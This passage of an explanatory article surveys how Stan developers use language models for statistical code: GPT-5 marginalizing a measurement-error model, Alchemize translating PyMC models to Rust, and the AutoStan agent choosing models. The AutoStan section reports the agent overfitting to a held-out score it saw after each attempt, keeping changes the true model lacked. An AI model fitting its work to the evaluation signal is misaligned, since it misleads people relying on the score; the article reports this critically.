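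| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 3.96 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.14 |

Treating the measurement as exact would always give a prediction of 4 ± 1, which is nearly right in the first row. In the second row, the measurement and the population average count equally, so the best guess for x is 1 and the prediction for y is 2 ± 1.73. In the third row, the measurement is so noisy that it barely moves the prediction away from zero.

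The program worked on the first attempt. Its effective sample size was about half the number of draws, compared with about 1% for Carpenter's version, so it needs roughly one-fiftieth as many draws to reach the same effective sample size. Carpenter gave no running times, but each draw should also take less computation because it no longer includes a value of x for every case.

GPT-5 also wrote that mu_x could be integrated out as well, but that this would make all the observations depend on one another and would usually slow the sampler down. It recommended keeping mu_x as a parameter.

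Carpenter found that the results matched those from a much longer run of the full model. This is stronger evidence than the recovery of g in Claude's case study. The full model came from Gelman and Carpenter and didn't use GPT-5's algebra, so a wrong variance or a missing term would probably have made the two sets of estimates disagree. If the long run was the one with ten times the usual iterations, its effective sample size was about 400, enough to estimate each posterior mean to within about 5% of a posterior standard deviation. Carpenter still planned to work through all the mathematics before adding the example to the User's Guide, and he asked GPT-5 for an explanation that the guide's readers could follow.

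In the comments, HJ Hornbeck asked how Carpenter could be confident that GPT-5 had not copied a published version of this model or a similar one. Carpenter agreed that similar derivations were online, some of them on Gelman's blog, but he was sure that nobody had published this exact example in Stan. He thought GPT-5 had applied general knowledge to a new case. Gelman said that econometricians routinely write the model as a joint normal distribution, which makes it obvious how to integrate everything out. The result was therefore standard, and GPT-5's contribution was to adapt it to Carpenter's program without a mistake. The trial is weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would handle statistical models whose integrals are not in textbooks.

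### Why Gelman keeps the latent variables

Gelman thanked Carpenter and called marginalizing a good idea in practice, but it wasn't what he wanted for this example. He had written the model to show a class how easy it is to set up and fit a regression with measurement error, and had expected it to fit without trouble. He prefers to keep the latent variables when he can because that makes it easier to add complexity to the model.

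Gelman's version is easier to adapt than GPT-5's, which is faster. If the measuring device is sometimes badly wrong, its errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution. To allow for this in Gelman's version, the user replaces "normal" with "student_t" in the line for x_star and supplies one more number. In GPT-5's version, the formulas for v and m no longer hold, and there may be no simple ones to replace them. The formulas also fail if the effect of x on y is curved, and in either case a student who had learned only GPT-5's version would have to start again.

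The model of coaching programmes in eight schools in Gelman's textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* has ten unknowns. He and his co-authors integrated out nine of them because a ten-dimensional posterior was so awkward to work with at the time. He now rarely does such integrals, and in Stan he fits the same model with all ten unknowns.

He also noted that the computation's speed depends heavily on sigma_x_star, a value Carpenter's post did not give. The fiftyfold gain therefore applies to one dataset, and the gain on another could be quite different. Carpenter replied with a link to the program and the data.

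Gelman hoped that WALNUTS, a new sampler that Carpenter and his colleagues were developing, could fit the version with latent variables. Carpenter doubted it. WALNUTS can adjust its step size as it runs, but he feared that this model also needed the sampler to rescale the parameters differently in different parts of the posterior. To test a new sampler on the model, he needed accurate posterior means and variances, and the full program was too slow to compute them. One attempt had taken a couple of minutes to reach an effective sample size of about 20, and he didn't want to wait ten hours. He expected to get the reference values from the marginalized version instead.

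## Everyday use, data analysis and the bloggers' disagreements

Language models usually wrote whole programs in the trials, but the Stan developers more often give them smaller tasks in their daily work. They prefer tasks whose results they can check against something they already trust.

### What the Stan developers hand over

In May 2026 Carpenter needed to calculate the effective sample size for chains that could differ in length, because a sampler he was developing ran its chains independently. He gave Claude Opus 4.7 the Stan function for this calculation and code he had already written for uneven chains. Claude wrote a C++ function that, like Stan's, lowers the estimate when the chains disagree. Carpenter found it very easy to confirm that the new code matched Stan's method, and he changed only a few details of style. The two functions should also return the same number on chains of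 equal length, which would make a simple test.

Carpenter was more protective of the sampler itself. He and Brian Ward, a programmer at the Flatiron Institute, wrote all the code for the first release of Walnutpie, the Python package built around WALNUTS, while Claude helped with code review and testing. In the release announcement, Carpenter said this was "not out of principle" but because he and Ward preferred the control of working by hand. Walnutpie does calculate effective sample size for uneven chains, as Claude's function did. Carpenter doesn't say whether he and Ward rewrote that function, so he may have overlooked it in the announcement.

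Mitzi Morris noticed the wrong row in Carpenter's baseball data and used Claude to research it. Claude compared the 1975 paper by Efron and Carl Morris, an R package called pscl and a tutorial for Bean Machine, another modelling system. The paper gives only the surname Williams. The R package had expanded it to Billy Williams but kept Walt Williams's team and rest-of-season results. The tutorial contained the same mixed row as Carpenter's file, with 205 hits in 636 at-bats and a batting average of .251.

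Arithmetic supports Claude's correction. The row is inconsistent, since 205/636 is .322, while the figures Claude gave for Walt Williams, 79 hits in 315 at-bats, do give .251. It is less clear who copied from whom, but Meta released Bean Machine several years after Carpenter's case study, so the tutorial may have taken the row from Carpenter.

Other developers described similar habits on the Stan forum. drezap started the thread *Using AI Generated Code* by asking whether anyone had merged such code into a real project. scholz replied that Claude Opus had written much of the code for a proposed binary file format for Stan but couldn't yet be left to work unsupervised. Another participant, whose wording closely matches Carpenter's comments on the blog, said he had used models for all of his plotting and data preparation, and almost always as a code reviewer.

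That participant had also asked GPT for code to convert numbers to ranks, which the newer version of R-hat requires. GPT's code called a standard function, argsort, twice. For the values 30, 10 and 20, the first call lists their positions from smallest to largest as 2, 3, 1. Applying argsort to that list gives 3, 1, 2, the ranks of the original values. He hadn't known the trick and thought his own version would have been terrible. He argued that users who check everything until they understand it needn't worry about losing their skills. Another forum member was less confident, because the pressure to be productive encourages people to accept working code they don't fully understand.

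Code in an unfamiliar area is harder to judge. Carpenter used a model to get a working but inelegant build in CMake, a tool that controls how C++ projects compile. The experience led him to warn about quality control outside one's own expertise. Anyone can see that a build runs, but judging whether it will be easy to maintain takes some knowledge of CMake.

### R, small chores and productivity

The bloggers seem to have written much less about R than about Stan. The closest example is a chore that Price gave ChatGPT before he trusted it with whole programs. He had a table whose column names all began with "mm", some of them with parentheses, and he wanted a function "to remove all of that". He doesn't name the language. In R, one line would do it:

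```r
names(d) <- sub("^mm", "", gsub("[()]", "", names(d)))
```

His request is ambiguous, because "all of that" might mean only the parentheses. But a wrong guess would be obvious as soon as he looked at the column names, unlike the reversed limit in his forecasting model.

Programmers used to post questions like this on Stack Overflow for other programmers to answer. By July 2023, Carpenter had almost stopped using the site. A commenter on *Slides on large language models for statisticians* (2023) asked whether such sites would fade away and leave ChatGPT without new material to learn from. That loss could matter more for Stan, which has much less public code than R.

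Carpenter makes a modest claim about his productivity, saying that he makes more plots and dreads the work less but hasn't written more papers. This is one person's impression, and a count of papers would miss any improvement in their quality.

Gelman does not appear to have published a trial of a model writing Stan or R code for him. He has been blunt about machine-written prose, and in *To the three different people who sent me chatbot emails today* (Gelman, 2026) he asked the senders to send him the prompt instead.

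### Alchemize and skills

Carpenter's post on Alchemize was about handing over a larger part of the process. PyMC is a Python library that does much the same job as Stan, and Thomas Wiecki, one of its main developers, is a partner in the consultancy PyMC Labs. The company's Alchemize uses Claude to translate a PyMC model into Rust, a language that compiles to fast code. PyMC Labs' *Transalchemy* describes four steps:

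1. Software reads the model's parameters and structure, then calculates its log density and gradients (the slopes in each direction) at several test points.
2. Claude writes a Rust program for the same model.
3. The system compiles the program and compares its log density and gradients with the reference values.
4. If the program fails to compile or the numbers differ, Claude reads the errors, revises the code and tries again.

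This comparison is stricter than checking R-hat. For example, it would catch the miscopied BUGS prior. At a slope of 2, the intended normal(0, 100) prior contributes about −5.5 to the log density, while the faulty normal(0, 0.0001) contributes about −200 million. But if the PyMC model already contains the mistake, Claude's version will reproduce it and pass the comparison.

PyMC Labs measured how long 500,000 evaluations of the log density and gradient took in the Rust code and in the compiled code that Nutpie, a fast sampler for PyMC, normally uses. The company reported the time per evaluation, which gives these totals:

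| Model | Tokens Claude used | Existing code | Rust code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 40,000 | 0.48 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Linear regression | 54,000 | 0.80 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| Hierarchical model | 153,000 | 1.3 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Gaussian process (a flexible curve) | 467,000 | 58 seconds | 18 seconds |

The Rust code is three to seven times faster, but for the three simpler models it saves less than a second, which is less time than Claude would need to write the program. The translation makes sense for a slow model or one that somebody will run many times. PyMC Labs also used the method to translate all 120 models in posteriordb, a collection for testing samplers, from Stan to PyMC.

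Some readers disliked the design. One pointed out that agreement at a few test points can't prove that two programs agree everywhere. A software engineer, otherwise enthusiastic about language models, suggested having one write a general translator from PyMC to Rust, which, as ordinary software, would give the same result every time and use fewer tokens. Wiecki had chosen to translate each PyMC model separately because that was quicker to develop.

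Carpenter said the next step was to leave PyMC out and just tell the agent about the model. That would remove the source of the reference values, so the agent would need some other way to check its work. He called the current version "much more controllable and testable".

Carpenter was also interested in skills, files of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. Chris Fonnesbeck had written one for PyMC. Carpenter compared writing these files to writing a textbook for a bot, and hoped that one textbook-sized set would eventually cover every kind of model. For Stan, he would include the function reference, two of Gelman's textbooks and the new book *Bayesian Workflow*. He wondered whether skills could help with very hard models, such as the large Stan program in EpiNow2, which tracks epidemics. He also expected that somebody would have to retest the skills whenever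 the language models changed.

Carpenter admitted he didn't know how much skills help. Jeremy Magland had built a helper that condensed Stan's reference manual to about 1,000 tokens and could search the User's Guide, but he never measured the improvement. Nitzan offered a similar tool in *Custom chatgpt for coding in Stan*, and a forum member asked for a comparison with ordinary chatbots.

One commenter on the Alchemize post had tried such a comparison, asking Claude Opus 4.6 to identify from data alone the model that had generated them. Claude worked either unaided, with a skill, or with a paper on Bayesian workflow, and did best with the skill, though "not by a wide margin". Another commenter, a data scientist in industry, had built a model in the NumPyro library using a language model without any added skills. The language model wrote the routine code for running and checking the fit,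 which had always been the most laborious part, but the commenter reviewed its work throughout.

### An agent that chooses the model

In Alchemize, a person has already chosen the statistical model. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) leaves that choice to the agent as well. Dürr gave Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) a dataset, a short description and 56 lines of general instructions. The agent writes a Stan program and runs a script that fits it. The script returns the sampler's diagnostics and a score computed on held-out data that the agent can't read. The agent then keeps or reverses its latest change and tries another. It stops after three attempts in a row without improvement, or after 20 in total.

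The score is the negative log predictive density:

−(1/N) × Σ log(average of p(y[n] | θ) over the posterior draws of θ),

where the sum runs over the N held-out observations. Lower is better. A drop of 0.84 means that the model gives a typical held-out observation about 2.3 times as much probability density as before. The score penalises intervals that are too wide as well as ones that are too narrow.

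Dürr used simulated data for most of the tests, so he could also calculate the score of the true model.

| Data | First program | Best program | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 groups, 8 observations each | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.494 |
| 20 groups, 40 observations each | 1.404 | 1.401 | 1.404 |
| Varying slopes, 15 groups | 1.818 | 1.274 | 1.263 |
| Curve with outliers, 68 observations | 2.248 | 1.124 | 0.944 |
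| Curve with outliers, 500 observations | 2.159 | 1.226 | 1.144 |
| German football results | 1.566 | 1.543 | unknown |

In the larger outlier test, the agent started with a straight line and normal errors. In its first revision, it switched to a cubic curve and a heavy-tailed error distribution, which produced the drop of 0.84. Later it modelled the outliers as a separate group with a wider spread. When it tried to estimate that spread from the data, R-hat rose to 1.52, so it went back to a fixed value of 10. The final program slightly outperformed TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, which scored 1.250. AutoStan also produces a Stan program that a statistician can read.

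The agent kept changing the model after the real improvements had stopped. With 40 observations per group, it gave each group its own error variance and switched to heavy-tailed errors, although the true model had neither feature. It then tested removing the heavy tails, but kept them because the score got worse by 0.002. With varying slopes, it added a bend to straight lines. The agent couldn't see the held-out data, but it received a score on them after every attempt and gradually adapted the model to them. Dürr acknowledged this overfitting and suggested cross-validation or periodically changing the held-out data.

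A model can also get a good predictive score when it is wrong about the science. In AutoStan, the formula for a sliding block would score about the same as the correct formula for Galileo's rolling ball, because a wrong value of g makes up for the difference.

When Dürr described *AutoStan* on the Stan forum, Aki Vehtari, one of Stan's developers, wasn't surprised that it worked, given how many case studies are online. Vehtari used Claude to write and edit Stan code, but not in a fully automated way. He would give an agent more context and tell it which components to test, and he wanted to see the scores of the intermediate models, which Dürr said the program already logs. He thought agents could speed up exploring models, but that users still had to understand the results because agents "do make silly things, too".

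### Hullman on suggestions and beliefs

Jessica Hullman had raised the underlying problem two years earlier in *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024), where she distinguished suggestions about code from requests to analyse data. Asking models for an analysis, she wrote, is closer to "letting them tell us what to believe". The forking paths in her title are the many choices an analyst makes, any of which could change the result.

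She asked readers to imagine that they knew little statistics and could get help from a rule-based program, a human consultant or a language model. The program's failures would be easiest to predict. The consultant and the model are both black boxes, but the consultant probably relies on a smaller set of principles. She understood the fear that models would make analysis more mindless, recommend whatever method is most popular and later learn from the results.

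Hullman still didn't want experts to avoid language models. People are poor at keeping several possible explanations in mind, and she thought an assistant could track their assumptions and interrupt them at the right moment. She also suggested giving separate agents access to different parts of the data, an idea similar to AutoStan's hidden test set. She had paid for ChatGPT until recently, but found it useful only for little things.

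Carpenter was much more enthusiastic in the comments. He found ChatGPT "indispensable for just about everything" and thought GPT-4 was already good at the kind of criticism Hullman wanted. When she said she liked to make things from scratch, he asked whether that included the linear algebra behind a regression in R. Some of his colleagues refused to use Stan because it was a black box, but he doubted they wrote their own linear algebra libraries.

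That comparison works for software with a known method and years of testing, but a language model's advice can change with the wording of the question. Carpenter's answer was to check the advice as he would a colleague's work. He also said he left a tenured job at Carnegie Mellon in 1996, when he had about ten students and felt he couldn't keep up. A model can produce work much faster than ten students, so time for checking may become the limit.

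Hullman (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, described how easily Claude Code can replicate a paper's analysis and then vary it. This makes it simple to run a multiverse analysis, which tries every reasonable combination of analytic choices. Five choices with three options each would give 243 analyses. A reader could use them to see whether a result is fragile, but an author could also search them for the most favorable result.

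### The photocopier, the calculator and Plato

The sharpest dispute came in the comments on the Alchemize post. Carpenter had written that the unreliability of MCMC was the biggest obstacle to using Bayesian models in practice. A commenter asked why anyone with that concern would recommend language models. The commenter argued that the remedy for unreliability was human understanding, and that Carpenter was helping to destroy science, which is a human cultural activity.

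Gelman replied that nobody planned to turn on the model and walk away, and that people would use it to build code they could run, alter and check, much as he already assembled programs from published examples. He compared it to the photocopier, which had spared people from taking notes by hand without destroying science. He conceded that "we do indeed lose a lot" by giving up copying by hand, but thought photocopying had still been worth it. He relied on Carpenter's word about whether models help with the steps of his own routine.

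Carpenter conceded less. He said he combined language models with human understanding, and that Claude had written the effective-sample-size function interactively. He didn't see how such help destroyed science any more than calculators or spreadsheets had destroyed people's ability to do advanced mathematics. He added that Plato had had similar worries about writing.

He had quoted the passage from Plato's *Phaedrus* at length in *What do Socrates, Herb Simon, and Andrew Gelman have in common?* Socrates warns that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem to know much while knowing almost nothing. He also complains that a text can't answer questions and just repeats itself. Language models do answer questions, so only the first complaint applies to them. Carpenter has made good use of this ability, for instance by asking models to translate advanced mathematical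 notation into a form he finds easier.

His examples show that people have often exaggerated the harm from new tools, but they don't show how much a particular user will lose. A calculator is also far more dependable than GPT-4 was when it gave Price the mistaken explanation that a limit was repelling his forecasts. The critic's worry applies most to users who can't recognise such a mistake.

In October 2024 a teacher commented on the blog that sophomores had gained little from language models. A commenter on Hullman's post suggested a possible reason, which is that getting good answers requires some scepticism that people new to a subject probably lack. Another commenter had shown students ChatGPT answers that were better than many of their own, but he could steer ChatGPT only because he already had a good idea of the possibilities.

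Carpenter calls the models "amazing tutors" because a learner can keep asking for more detail. Gelman, as Carpenter understands it, doesn't allow phones or computers in his classes, so that students pay attention. Herb Simon, whose classes Carpenter attended in the 1980s, went further and banned pens and paper, except for students who submitted an essay defending note-taking. Carpenter wouldn't give up any of these tools, but he calls his attitude "purely theoretical", since he last taught a college class in 1996.
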